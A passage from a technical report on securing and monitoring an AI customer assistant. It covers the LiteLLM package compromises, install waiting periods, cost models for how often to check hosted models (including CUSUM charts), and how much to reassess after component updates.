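In March, attackers used the compromised Trivy scanner to get a key that let them upload packages to PyPI under LiteLLM's name. They published two versions containing code that stole passwords and keys from the computers it ran on. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), the first user report arrived 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, and PyPI quarantined the release 1 hour 12 minutes after that, for a total of 2 hours 32 minutes. SC Media reported a total of 40 minutes, but PyPI is better placed to know. The malicious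 versions had more than 119,000 downloads before the quarantine.

PyPI used the download count to estimate how many installations take whatever is newest. LiteLLM normally has 15 to 20 million installations a week, or about 1,700 a minute, and during the attack the malicious versions averaged:

$$\frac{119{,}000}{152\text{ minutes}}\approx 783\text{ per minute}$$

So between 40% and 50% of installations didn't pin a version. Dholakia and Jaffer report that one of LiteLLM's own deployment paths had pinned dependencies and didn't rely on the malicious packages.

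*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the October attack to a mistake in May, when someone at LiteLLM put a configuration file containing a master key in a public repository. The company quickly noticed and removed the file, but never canceled the key. On 10 October an attacker used the key to enter an internal tool for running coding agents and found an access token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organization. That token gave the attacker control of every repository. The attacker then stole tokens from two engineers.

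LiteLLM's releases normally need approval from a special account tied to a physical device in its office. That week the company was letting any two engineers start and approve a release, so that it could publish fixes more often. The attacker pointed the release system at a malicious repository, started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. Wang notes that the owner's token would have let the attacker remove the approval rule anyway.

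LiteLLM 1.107.0 was published at about 11:40 UTC on 21 October. The company learned that the release was malicious shortly before 13:00, and PyPI froze it at 13:23, after about 49,000 downloads. Fixing the container images took until 14:20 because the company had to wake the people with access to them. Cornelißen (2026), in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*, reports that four image tags, including `latest` and `main-stable`, pointed to infected images until then. Operators who pulled a "stable" image during that time to avoid brand-new code also got the malware.

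### What a waiting period would have prevented

A waiting period is the minimum age a release must reach before the shop may install it. In the Python installer uv, the setting `exclude-newer = "P3D"` hides every package file less than three days old, including transitive dependencies. In pip, `uploaded-prior-to` does the same. If PyPI removes a malicious release on its first day, an installer with this setting never installs it.

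The three malicious packages with published times were available for only a few hours:

| Release | Time on PyPI |
|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March | 2 hours 32 minutes |
| Telnyx, March (a package for phone and messaging services) | 3 hours 42 minutes |
| LiteLLM, October | 1 hour 44 minutes |

A wait of one day would have blocked all three, and PyPI's example of three days would have left a wide margin. Pip's setting wouldn't have helped with the October container images, because it covers only Python packages. For images, the shop has to pin the hash and apply the wait itself when it chooses a new image.

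Three cases are thin evidence for how long malicious releases usually last. Even if they were a random sample of all malicious releases, the data would be compatible with up to 63% of such releases lasting longer than four hours:

$$1-0.05^{1/3}\approx 0.63$$

All three were in widely used packages, where someone was likely to notice quickly, so they weren't a random sample. Malware in a little-used dependency of a dependency could stay up for weeks, and a three-day wait would not protect against it.

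The danger of installing at once also depends on how often the shop builds its software. Say it fetched the newest LiteLLM once a night, at a random hour. Its chance of hitting the March window was 152 minutes in 1,440, or 10.6%, and its chance of hitting the October one was 7.2%. The chance of catching at least one was:

$$1-(1-0.106)(1-0.072)\approx 0.17$$

A team whose automatic tests fetched the newest version every hour would have caught both.

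### A rule with two speeds

Waiting pays when it avoids more harm than it causes. Let *m* be the probability that a new release is malicious, *a* the daily probability that attackers use the old version's flaw against the shop, and *w* the wait in days. If *L* is the loss in each case, and the wait is long enough for others to find the malware, then for small probabilities waiting is better when:

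$$a\times w\times L_{\text{flaw}}<m\times L_{\text{malware}}$$

For a release that fixes no security flaw, *a* is zero and waiting is always better, apart from the delay to new features. For a security fix to the gateway, the two losses are similar because attackers get the shop's model keys either way. The condition then becomes *a* < *m*/*w*. Suppose LiteLLM published 100 releases in 2026. Three were malicious, so *m* is 3%, and a three-day wait is worthwhile if the chance of an attack is below 1% a day.

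That figure is rough and comes from an unusually bad year for one package, but it is still useful because most cases aren't close to it. The daily risk is far above 1% for a public flaw in an exposed gateway, which anyone can attack without a key, and probably far below 1% for a flaw in a tool that only the shop's own staff can reach. For a package with a clean record, *m* is much smaller, and the shop should install its security fixes sooner.

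The formula also points to two ways out of the conflict. Checking a release before installing it lowers *m*, and isolating the vulnerable service lowers *a*. This gives the shop a simple rule:

| Release | What to do |
|---|---|
| Ordinary: no security fix, or a fix with a deadline of 14 days or more | Wait three days, test, then install |
| Urgent: a fix with a three-day deadline, or any flaw that attackers are using against systems like the shop's | Isolate the service now, check the release, and install it the same day |

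A three-day wait fits inside a 14-day deadline, so it is a problem only for vulnerabilities with a three-day deadline, which made up 1% of those found in CISA's trial. The wait runs from the day the new version is uploaded, not the day the shop hears of the flaw. Liu and colleagues found that maintainers often release a fix before the flaw becomes public. If that fix is already more than three days old, the shop can install it at once without breaking its own rule.

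For an urgent fix to the gateway, the steps would be:

1. **Isolate.** Block outside connections to the gateway. If the assistant depends on them, it can call the open-weight model directly and hand the hard questions to staff until the gateway is back. This takes minutes if someone has rehearsed it.
2. **Save the evidence.** Copy the logs and the database's query history before changing anything, in case an attacker got there first.
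3. **Pick the smallest change.** Use the oldest version that contains the fix. It has had the most time for others to examine it, and it changes the least besides.
4. **Check the release.** Confirm the version number in the project's advisory and in one independent source. Compare the package's files with those of the version now running. In both LiteLLM attacks, a malicious version contained a new file ending in `.pth`, which Python runs every time it starts, even for programs that never use LiteLLM.
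5. **Try it without anything worth stealing.** Run it for an hour in an isolated container with fake keys, and log every address it tries to contact.
6. **Install it by hash**, then reopen the gateway.

Steps 4 and 5 would probably have exposed both LiteLLM attacks because the malware started working immediately, but they won't reliably catch malware that is better hidden.

The urgent path is too risky to use every week. Lbath and colleagues cite figures showing that projects accepted 65% of automated security updates to their dependencies, and that 3% broke the build. At 3% each, 20 hurried updates would have about a 46% chance of breaking the build at least once.

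### Objections to waiting

Waiting to install a new version works only if other people examine it first. PyPI received 13 reports from users about the March malware, and according to Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys*, people discovered the malware because a bug in it crashed machines. Willison (2026) describes one user who had Claude examine a fresh download in an isolated container. Claude confirmed that the code was malicious and suggested contacting PyPI's security address. If everyone had waited three days to install the new version, no machines would have crashed on the first day, and the malware might have gone unnoticed until the fourth.

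I don't think this defeats the idea, but it does weaken it.

Security researchers scan new uploads to PyPI without running them in production. PyPI quarantined the Telnyx package automatically after reports from people it trusts, and LiteLLM caught its own October release within an hour and a half. None of this depends on ordinary users installing new versions early. It is unknown how much longer detection would take if most users waited.

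An attacker can also write malware that stays inactive for longer than the usual wait. A longer wait helps against this only if somebody reads the code in the meantime.

Attackers can also exploit the urgent path. Dependabot and Renovate, two popular programs that update dependencies automatically, skip the waiting period for security updates by default. PyPI recommends pairing the wait with vulnerability scanning so that fixes aren't delayed. But an attacker who controls a project, as in October, could label a malicious release as an urgent fix and perhaps publish a false advisory to support it. The shop should let these programs propose urgent updates, but have a person carry out the checks before an update reaches the gateway.

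Some security fixes aren't labeled as such, because the maintainers didn't realize the bug was exploitable or preferred not to draw attention to it. The shop would treat such a release as ordinary and wait three days to install it, while attackers who read the code change could work out the flaw. That risk is a reason not to extend the wait to a month.

For many organizations, though, the larger risk is that they never install an update they postponed. Tenable cites Verizon's finding that organizations fully fixed only 26% of KEV flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and took a median of 43 days to fix a flaw completely. A three-day wait hardly matters by comparison, provided that it ends automatically. On the fourth day, the shop can have a program open the update, run the tests and notify a named engineer, so that the old version stays in place only if someone decides to keep it.

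## Choosing how often to check

The shop can run each of its checks anywhere from once a month to once a minute. Frequent checks shorten the time a bad change goes unnoticed, but every check costs something and can raise a false alarm that someone has to investigate. Engineers faced the same trade-off with machines that fail without visible signs. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* defines the best schedule as the one that minimizes the cost of checking plus the expected loss from undetected failures.

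### A cost model

Suppose the shop tests its hosted model every *T* days. Each test costs *c* and has a probability *a* of raising a false alarm, which costs *F* to investigate. Checking therefore costs, per day:

$$\frac{c+aF}{T}$$

The other cost is the harm a change does before the shop detects it. If a change is equally likely at any moment between two checks, the next check comes *T*/2 days later on average, a result that *Maintenance Theory of Reliability* also gives for periodic inspection. That check detects the change with probability *p*. Detection takes 1/*p* checks on average, so 1/*p* − 1 of them miss, and each miss adds another *T* days:

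$$\text{average delay}=\frac{T}{2}+T\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)=T\left(\frac{1}{p}-\frac{1}{2}\right)$$

If there are *r* changes per day, and each does *h* dollars of harm per day until the shop detects it, the total cost per day is:

$$C(T)=\frac{c+aF}{T}+r\,h\,T\left(\frac{1}{p}-\frac{1}{2}\right)$$

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The total is lowest where its derivative is zero:

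$$-\frac{c+aF}{T^2}+r\,h\left(\frac{1}{p}-\frac{1}{2}\right)=0 \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad T^*=\sqrt{\frac{c+aF}{r\,h\left(\frac{1}{p}-\frac{1}{2}\right)}}$$

At this interval, the shop spends as much on checks and false alarms as it loses to undetected changes.

### The best interval for the hosted model

Only two of the inputs come from measurements:

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Change rate, *r* | 0.86 a year | Suspected changes on 189 commercial endpoints |
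| Cost per check, *c* | $0.000016 | One log probability request at GPT-4.1 prices |
| Detection probability, *p* | 0.9 | Assumption |
| False alarm rate, *a* | 0.001 | Assumption |
| Cost of a false alarm, *F* | $200 | Assumption: a few hours of an engineer's time |
| Harm per day, *h* | $50 | Assumption: two wrong refunds of $25 |

With these values, the shop should check about every 40 hours:

$$T^*=\sqrt{\frac{0.000016+0.001\times 200}{\frac{0.86}{365}\times 50\times 0.611}}\approx 1.7\text{ days}$$

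The cost of investigating alarms determines the best interval, because false alarms add an average of 20 cents to each check, 12,500 times the price of the request. Without false alarms, the best interval would fall to about 21 minutes if each check used one request, or 68 minutes if it used ten, as in the benchmark test.

Query prices matter more for tests that use long benchmarks. Chauvin and colleagues mention DailyBench, a project that ran a benchmark on five models four times a day. It stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day, or 25 cents per model per run. At that price, with the shop's other inputs unchanged, the best interval would be 2.5 days, ten times DailyBench's six-hour interval.

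The next table shows what other intervals would cost the shop with the log probability test:

| Interval | Checks and false alarms, per year | Harm before detection, per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $1,752 | $1 | $1,753 |
| 1 day | $73 | $26 | $99 |
| 1.7 days | $44 | $44 | $88 |
| 7 days | $10 | $184 | $194 |
| 30 days | $2 | $788 | $791 |

The shop doesn't need to hit the best interval exactly. An interval *x* times too long or too short multiplies the cost by:

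$$\frac{1}{2}\left(x+\frac{1}{x}\right)$$

Being wrong by a factor of two therefore adds only 25%.

### Changing the assumptions

Each row below changes one input and keeps the others:

| Changed input | Best interval |
|---|---|
| None | 1.7 days |
| 2.4 changes a year, the rate in the border-input study | 1.0 day |
| Harm of $5 a day | 5.3 days |
| Harm of $500 a day | 13 hours |
| Detection probability of 0.5 | 1.1 days |
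| False alarm rate of 1% | 5.3 days |
| $1,000 to investigate a false alarm | 3.7 days |

The square root makes the interval less sensitive to a wrong guess about daily harm. If the shop's guess is off by a factor of ten, its interval is off by a factor of about 3.2 and its costs are 74% higher than with the best interval, which is tolerable given that nobody can measure daily harm precisely.

A stricter threshold lowers both the false alarm rate and the detection probability. When checks are cheap, the stricter threshold is often better. Suppose it cuts the false alarm rate to 0.01% and the detection probability to 0.6. The best interval becomes about 9 hours, and the yearly cost falls from $88 to $38, because a miss now delays detection by only another 9 hours.

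This reasoning assumes that each check has an independent chance of detecting the change. *Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections* solves a more general version of the problem, in which tests also take time and failures can follow any pattern. But a given test can't detect some changes, however often the shop runs it. A text-only test, for example, has a *p* of zero for OpenAI's image bug, so the shop needs a different test.

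### How false alarms accumulate

A false alarm rate of 0.1% sounds low. Over a year of hourly checks it produces about nine false alarms on a single endpoint:

$$24\times 365\times 0.001\approx 8.8$$

The same endpoint would have about 0.86 real changes a year, so nine alarms in ten would be false. A team with ten endpoints would investigate 88 false alarms a year, and after dozens of them, people may stop looking carefully. Checking every 1.7 days cuts false alarms to about one per endpoint every four and a half years.

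The simplest remedy is to repeat a test that raises an alarm before telling anyone. If the two results are independent, an unchanged model triggers both alarms one time in a million, while a changed one does so 81% of the time. With those values, the best interval between tests is about 72 minutes, and the yearly cost is around $3.

The two results are often not independent, though. If unusual traffic on the provider's servers caused the first alarm, a repeat five minutes later may give the same result, so the shop should wait several hours. An unrepresentative reference sample is worse, because it distorts every later comparison. The shop can afford a reference of 1,000 responses, which costs less than two cents at $0.000016 per request.

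### CUSUM charts

Requiring two alarms in a row doesn't help with a small change that rarely sets off even one. A CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up evidence from successive checks instead. Chauvin and colleagues haven't tried it, but they name it as an alternative to their own alarm rule.

The shop first runs its test many times on the unchanged endpoint to learn the average score and the standard deviation. It then expresses each new score *z* as a number of standard deviations above that average and updates a running total:

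$$S_t=\max\left(0,\;S_{t-1}+z_t-k\right)$$

The allowance *k* is usually half the shift the operator wants to detect. Subtracting it from each score pulls the total back toward zero while the endpoint is unchanged. After a change, most scores exceed the allowance, and the total climbs until it passes a limit and triggers the alarm.

Here is a run with invented scores, an allowance of 0.5 and a limit of 5. The model changes after the fourth check.

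| Check | Score | Score minus 0.5 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.8 | −1.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| 7 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| 8 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 4.4 |
| 9 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 5.7 (alarm) |

A rule that evaluates each check separately, with a 0.1% false alarm rate, raises an alarm only when a score exceeds 3.09. No score in the table does, so this rule would have raised no alarms.

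Statisticians describe such charts by their average run length, the average number of checks before an alarm. It should be long when nothing has changed and short when something has. These values assume independent, normally distributed scores:

| Rule | Run length with no change | After a shift of 1 standard deviation | After a shift of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score above 3.09 | 1,000 | 55 | 1.2 |
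| CUSUM, limit 5 | About 940 | 10 | 2.0 |
| CUSUM, limit 8 | About 19,000 | 16 | 2.8 |

With hourly checks, the first two rules raise a false alarm about every 40 days, but CUSUM detects the small shift in 10 hours instead of 55. Raising the limit to 8 lengthens the time between false alarms to more than two years and adds only six hours to the delay. The single-score rule detects large shifts slightly faster, and an operator can run both.

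Average run lengths fit directly into the cost model. A single-check rule has a run length of 1/*a* with no change and 1/*p* after one, so replacing those with *N*₀ and *N*₁ gives the cost for any chart:

$$C(T)=\frac{c+F/N_0}{T}+r\,h\,T\left(N_1-\frac{1}{2}\right)$$

If every change were as small as one standard deviation, the single-score rule would cost the shop at least $820 a year. CUSUM with a limit of 8 and a check roughly every two hours would cost about $100.

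Real scores will depart from these assumptions. The log probability statistic can't be negative, so it isn't normally distributed. Successive checks also have to use separate responses. Chauvin and colleagues compared two adjacent windows of 24 responses every hour, so each comparison shared nearly all its data with the previous one. A CUSUM chart of those comparisons would count the same odd response repeatedly. The shop should replay a few weeks of its own recorded scores and raise the limit until false alarms are rare enough. Unlike the betting test for comparing two model versions, which caps the chance of ever raising a false alarm, a CUSUM chart will eventually raise one.

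### Changes that cluster

The model uses one average rate, but changes may come in bursts. Chauvin and colleagues found 37 suspected changes, including three between August and October 2025 on a Hermes model that Nebius hosted and three on a DeepSeek model that Fireworks hosted. If 37 changes were spread at random across 189 endpoints watched for equal times, the chance that at least one endpoint had three or more would be about 20%. The endpoints weren't all watched for the same time, and some providers change models more often than others, so this only hints that one change makes another more likely.

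Clustering doesn't lengthen the average delay, because a check that follows a burst detects all of it at once, but a fixed interval wastes effort in quiet periods. *Optimum Checking Schedules* lets the number of checks per day vary over time. In the shop's model, the best number of checks rises with the square root of the change rate. If changes are ten times as likely in the two weeks after an alarm or a provider's announcement, the shop should check about three times as often during those weeks.

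### Attackers who know the schedule

A dishonest reseller or an intruder can choose when to act. If the shop tests at noon every day, a reseller who has noticed could serve a cheaper model for 20 hours between tests and never fail one. More checks at fixed times would shorten the gaps, but the reseller could still switch models between checks.

Random timing removes it. Suppose a program wakes every hour and runs the test with a probability of 1 in 24, which still averages one test a day. The chance that at least one test lands in a given 20-hour stretch is:

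$$1-\left(\frac{23}{24}\right)^{20}\approx 0.57$$

If the test reliably recognizes the cheaper model, the shop would catch the reseller within five days about 99% of the time.

Random intervals can work worse than equal ones, depending on what the attacker knows. *FLIPIT* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2012) studies this with a game in which an attacker and a defender compete for control of something such as a secret key. Either can take control at any time, but each move lowers that player's score, and neither learns who holds control until making a move. If the attacker gets no information during the game, equal intervals with a random starting time beat any other schedule of the same average rate whose intervals are drawn independently from one distribution. But equal intervals do badly against an attacker who learns when the defender last moved, because the attacker can strike right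 afterwards. Exponentially distributed intervals, which the shop's hourly lottery approximates, make that knowledge useless. In experiments, the defender did better still by waiting a fixed time before each random interval.

The results of this game apply only loosely to checking, because a move in the game takes back control, whereas a check only reveals a change. Random intervals also lengthen the average delay in detecting an ordinary, unplanned change. In the shop's model, the delay is *T*/*p* with exponential intervals averaging *T*, compared with *T*(1/*p* − 1/2) with equal intervals of *T*. At a detection probability *p* of 0.9, that is 1.11 *T* instead of 0.61 *T*. The shop should therefore use equal intervals for a provider it trusts and random ones for a reseller.

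Surprise helps less with expensive tests run only once or twice a year. Krieger (2008), in *On the Asymptotic Behavior of a Discrete Time Inspection Game*, considers a plant that gets one inspection during the year and a complete one at the end. If the plant's operator knows the date of the first, it can break the rules undetected for at least half the year. Suppose the first inspection can come only at the end of the first, second or third quarter. The best plan is to choose these dates with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, which cuts the expected delay before detection from six months to 5.5. With many possible dates, the delay falls to about 37% of the year, or 4.4 months. Randomizing one inspection cuts the delay by about a quarter at most, and a second inspection would probably cut it further.

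### Harm that doesn't grow evenly

In the model, a change does the same harm every day, but some harm starts small and accelerates, for example if customers gradually discover that the assistant approves refunds it should refuse. Suppose harm grows with the square of the delay and reaches $350 after a week, the same total as at $50 a day. With a test that never misses, the best interval between checks rises from 1.8 to 2.6 days, because a change does little harm in the first few days.

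Attackers can use stolen credentials quickly. Martin reported that after the second malicious LiteLLM release, version 1.107.0 on 21 October 2026, the attacker was trying out stolen cloud credentials within about four and a half hours of the upload. A daily check has only a 19% chance of running in that time, and a check every 12 hours has a 38% chance. An hourly check always runs in time, but leaves someone at most four and a half hours to change the keys. If the shop can't both detect the release and respond in that time, checking somewhat more often gives it little protection against this kind of harm, and it should spend the money on prevention.

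*Minimax Policies for Unobservable Inspections* models an opponent who chooses when to act and harm that can grow unevenly. It gives an explicit solution for harm that grows evenly, but other patterns need a numerical calculation.

### When repair takes weeks

The cost model includes harm only until the shop detects a change, although harm continues until someone fixes the problem. Adding a fixed repair time to every delay raises the total cost without changing the best interval, but it makes faster checking less valuable compared with faster repair.

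The latest large measurements show that repair is slow. In Verizon's 2026 breach report, the median time to completely fix a flaw in the KEV catalog was 43 days, up from 32 the year before. The median number of such flaws an organization had to fix rose from 11 to 16, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point*.

*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports a median of only 9 days from detection to closure, based on more than a billion repair records that Abbasi's employer, Qualys, supplied to Verizon. The 9-day and 43-day figures probably measure different things. Qualys counts each affected installation separately, so a company with 100 servers might fix a typical one in 9 days and the last one in 43. The 9-day figure is the closer comparison for a company with a single gateway. Even by Qualys's count, 35% of installations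 were still vulnerable 28 days after the flaw entered the catalog, up from 27% a year earlier.

The table shows the average number of days from disclosure to repair if the scanner never misses. The 1.5-day column uses the 36 hours from the earlier gateway example.

| Scan interval | Repair in 1.5 days | Repair in 9 days | Repair in 43 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 5.0 | 12.5 | 46.5 |
| 1 day | 2.0 | 9.5 | 43.5 |
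| 1 hour | 1.5 | 9.0 | 43.0 |

Moving from weekly to daily scans cuts exposure by 60% for an operator that repairs vulnerabilities in 1.5 days, but by only 6% for one that takes 43 days. The slower operator would cut its exposure far more by returning to the previous year's repair time of 32 days.

But faster repair may not be possible. IT Brew's *By the numbers* reports that Alex Pinto, the lead author of Verizon's report, called faster patching "impossible" at current volumes and recommended defenses that limit what attackers can reach. Abbasi recommends automated repair, which Qualys sells. Limiting access makes early detection useful again. If the shop can block outside connections to its gateway within ten minutes of an alert, its exposure ends then, even if the patch takes another week.

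An alert is also useful only once somebody reads it. If the shop's engineer reads alerts only at nine each morning, the engineer learns of problems no sooner with hourly scans than with one daily scan at half past eight. Before shortening an interval, the shop should check who receives the alert at night and what that person is allowed to switch off.

### Schedules and events

The shop can also check between scheduled checks when something happens, such as a new deployment, a notice in a provider's changelog or a run of customer complaints. NIST's 2011 guidance for US agencies, *Information Security Continuous Monitoring for Federal Information Systems and Organizations*, recommends both scheduled and event-driven checks. The events it lists are incidents, new information about threats, significant changes to a system or its surroundings, and new uses.

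NIST gives criteria for setting schedules but no formula. It calls for more frequent checks on controls that change often, such as configuration settings and component inventories, than on stable ones such as personnel screening. It also calls for more frequent checks on systems where a failure would do more damage, components with known weaknesses, and anything attackers have begun to target. These criteria correspond to the change rate and the harm in the cost model. NIST also warns against using one interval for everything. Even within account management, account types rarely change but people leave all the time, so an agency should check for leftover accounts more often than it reviews account types.

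NIST suggests that if a manufacturer releases patches monthly, an organization might scan for vulnerabilities at least that often, but this example is now outdated. The first known attack on the gateway flaw came 5 days 7 hours after the advisory, and a monthly scan would have had only an 18% chance of running between the two.

Event-driven checks allow scheduled checks to be less frequent. If the provider announces three-quarters of its changes and the shop tests after every announcement, only the remaining quarter depend on scheduled checks. The best interval between scheduled checks then doubles, from 1.7 days to 3.3.

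Complaints can also serve as events. *Inspection Procedures when Failure Symptoms Are Delayed* models a system whose symptoms appear some time after it fails, so either an inspection or the symptoms can reveal the failure. Suppose complaints reveal a fault after an average of 7 days, with the same chance of doing so each day. Adding a monthly test that always detects the fault would cut the average delay only to 5.4 days, whereas a weekly one would cut it to 2.6. Infrequent tests therefore add little when complaints reveal faults quickly. But somebody has to recognize the complaints as symptoms, and Anthropic took weeks to do so in 2025.

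The shop can't rely on events alone, because a broken feed looks the same as a week with no events. Some changes also produce no event, such as when a provider changes a model without announcing it. Scheduled checks cover both cases. The shop can also use a known flaw to retest its scanner once a month.

### Intervals for the example system

**Hashes** almost never raise false alarms, as long as the shop updates its record with every deployment. Only computing time limits how often the shop can check them. A model file of 140 gigabytes takes a little over two minutes to hash at one gigabyte per second, so the shop can hash the weights daily and the much smaller code and configuration files hourly.

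Scanning for advisories more often creates no extra false alarms, unlike testing endpoints more often, because an irrelevant advisory takes the same effort to dismiss whether the scanner finds it in an hourly run or a weekly one. Attackers reached Marimo 9 hours 41 minutes after its advisory. A daily scan would have had a 40% chance of running before then, while an hourly scan would have left more than eight hours to respond. The scanner should run hourly and wake someone only for flaws in exposed components such as the gateway.

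**Endpoint tests** can run every hour or two if the team uses a CUSUM chart or confirms each alarm with a later test. Without either, one test every day or two is enough.

**Full behavioral tests** are the only ones for which the cost of running them dominates. Assume that a run costs $300 in model calls and staff time, detects a harmful change 80% of the time and has a 5% false alarm rate. Assume too that one change every five years gets past the endpoint test. With the same $50 of daily harm and $200 per false alarm:

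$$T^*=\sqrt{\frac{300+0.05\times 200}{\frac{0.2}{365}\times 50\times 0.75}}\approx 123\text{ days}$$

Without the endpoint test, the shop's full test would also have to catch the other 0.86 changes a year, and the best interval between full tests would be 53 days. Spending a few cents on endpoint requests therefore cuts the number of full tests by more than half.

| Check | Schedule | Events that call for an extra check |
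|---|---|---|
| Hashes of code and configuration | Hourly | Deployment or restart |
| Hashes of model weights | Daily | Deployment or restart |
| Tool definitions | None needed | Every connection |
| Advisories | Hourly | New bill of materials |
| Endpoint test | Every 1–2 hours with CUSUM, otherwise every 1–2 days | Provider announcement, run of complaints |
| Full behavioral test | Every four months | Confirmed endpoint alarm, planned change to a model or its serving engine |

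These intervals are only as good as the assumptions, and the shop should replace them with its own figures as it collects them. The cost of investigating an alarm becomes clear after the first few. The change rate takes much longer. If an endpoint shows no changes for a whole year, the true rate could still be as high as three a year, because at that rate a year without changes has a 5% chance:

$$e^{-3}\approx 0.05$$

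Even if the rate were really three a year, the shop would pay only about 20% more by checking every 1.7 days than by using the best interval.

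## Deciding how much to reassess after a change

The shop can't repeat its whole March evaluation after every update, and it rarely needs to. A change to one component casts doubt only on the conclusions that depended on that component, so the first step is to identify those conclusions.

### Tracing conclusions to components

When the shop approves the assistant, it can write down each conclusion, the evidence for it and the components behind that evidence:

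| Conclusion in March | Evidence | Outside components it rested on |
|---|---|---|
| Routine questions get correct answers | Graded answers | Open-weight model, vLLM, order-lookup tool |
| Hard questions get correct answers | Graded answers | Hosted model, gateway, both tools |
| The assistant refuses harmful requests | Attack prompts | Both models, vLLM |
| No customer sees another's data | Attack prompts, code review | Both models, vLLM, order-lookup tool |
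| No refund above €200 goes through without a person's approval | Tests of the shop's own code | None |
| Outsiders can't read the stored keys | Security test | Gateway and the packages inside it |

Each assessment conclusion needs to name the components it relies on and their exact versions from the bill of materials. When a component changes, a program can then list every conclusion that names it. An engineer decides whether the change could have affected each conclusion, preferably by comparing the old and new files, because release notes omit some changes. If the engineer can't explain why a conclusion should still hold, the organization treats it as untested.

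The refund limit needs no new test when a supplier changes something, because it rests only on the shop's own code.

EU product rules allow a manufacturer to reuse evidence in this way. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank, explains that the official guide to those rules doesn't require new tests of aspects that a modification leaves unaffected. (Apple and Microsoft are among the members that gave the series support or input.)

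The engineer may still misjudge what a change affects. As a check, the shop can rerun 30 inputs behind each conclusion it keeps, choosing ones the old version always got right. If the new version now fails on 10% of such inputs, the chance of seeing at least one failure is:

$$1-0.9^{30}\approx 0.96$$

### Levels of response

| Response | Trigger | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Record the change | No conclusion rests on what changed, such as a corrected typo in a model's documentation | $20 |
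| Run the regression set | The change could alter answers: a new serving engine, a confirmed endpoint alarm, an edited tool description | $300 |
| Add targeted tests | The change affects access, permissions or customer data, or the regression set shows one category getting worse | $1,260 |
| Reassess fully | A new base model, a new purpose, a new power such as moving money, or an expired approval | $9,600 |
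| Withdraw the version | A confirmed leak of customer data, a malicious component, or a serious category reliably worse than in March | Depends on the fallback |

The shop can withdraw a version as soon as it meets any of the triggers, without finishing the other tests. The shop should write the triggers down before seeing any results, because a team that wants to release an update can usually find a reason to excuse a failure.

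Draft EU guidance that CERRE describes includes two useful security questions, whether an update introduces new ways to attack the system and whether it changes the likelihood or impact of a known risk. A "yes" to either is a good reason for targeted tests.

The costs are rough estimates. They assume that staff time costs $75 an hour, and that each model call uses 2,000 input and 500 output tokens at the GPT-4.1 prices used earlier:

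$$\frac{2{,}000\times 3+500\times 12}{1{,}000{,}000}=0.012\text{ dollars per call}$$

Running 500 saved inputs three times each and having a model grade every answer takes 3,000 calls, which cost $36. Three and a half hours of an engineer's time brings the total to about $300. Targeted tests take two working days and 5,000 calls.

A full reassessment takes 15 working days and 50,000 model calls. The work might include two days updating the test inputs, three on regression tests and human grading, four searching for new attacks, three on tools and security, and three on analysis and approval. Labor accounts for $9,000 of the $9,600 total. If model calls cost four times as much, the total would rise by only 19%.

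Published figures give only a loose check on these estimates. The costs given for DailyBench (25 cents per model per run) and Model Equality Testing (a dollar per audit) leave out staff time. For a whole system, Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, reports a European Commission estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 in added compliance costs for certain high-risk systems. That estimate is a forecast of the cost of complying with a law, not a record of spending on tests.

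### Three changes to the assistant

Suppose a new vLLM release removes the Starlette flaw. The shop compares its files with those of the previous release. If only Starlette changed, all the evidence about the model's answers still holds, and half a day of security testing ($300) is enough to confirm that the flaw is gone and the access controls work. If the numerical code changed too, the shop also needs to run the regression set, which brings the total to $600.

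The shop controls both versions of the engine, so it can first run them side by side on the same weights and compare log probabilities. A large shift would be a reason to add targeted tests. At 1,000 tokens a second, the 1,500 answers in the regression set take about 13 minutes, so computing time is hardly a constraint. If attackers are already using the flaw, the shop should install the patch after the urgent security checks and run the regression set the same day.

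An unexplained shift in the hosted model casts doubt on every conclusion that refers to it. The shop runs the regression set and compares the answers with those it stored in March. Suppose the results are steady except for privacy, where the model now mentions other customers' orders slightly more often. The shop sends the hard questions to staff, runs targeted privacy tests and asks the provider what changed. This costs $1,860, including half a day for the correspondence.

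If the targeted tests find nothing wrong, the shop can resume using the model. It still doesn't know what the provider changed, so it would be sensible to test again within a few weeks.

In the third change, the shop replaces its open-weight base model with the developer's next generation. The old results on routine questions, harmful requests and privacy no longer apply. The test inputs and grading rules are still useful, but the shop needs to search for attacks again, because Mitra found that attacks developed against one generation rarely work on another. This change requires a full reassessment, which costs $9,600. If the new model fails, the shop can go back to the old weights, provided it kept them.

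Suppose an average year brings 12 engine patches at $600 each, 0.86 shifts in the hosted model and one new base model. Matching the amount of reassessment to the change would cost about $18,400 a year, compared with about $133,000 for a full reassessment every time.

### Small changes that add up

Suppose the shop accepts any version whose accuracy is within 2 points of the previous one. If six updates in a row each lower accuracy by 1.5 points, all six pass, and accuracy falls from 90% to 81%.

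The remedy is to compare each version with the last one that went through a full assessment. The second update is already 3 points below the March version and fails. Larger differences also take far fewer prompts to detect. By the earlier formula for independent prompts, the shop would need about 6,700 prompts per version to detect one loss of 1.5 points, but only about 240 to detect the whole 9-point loss.

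Permissions can accumulate in the same way. If each of ten updates lets the order-lookup tool read one more field of the customer database, no single update looks important. A reviewer who compares the current list of fields with the March list will see all ten added fields.

### Components that affect each other

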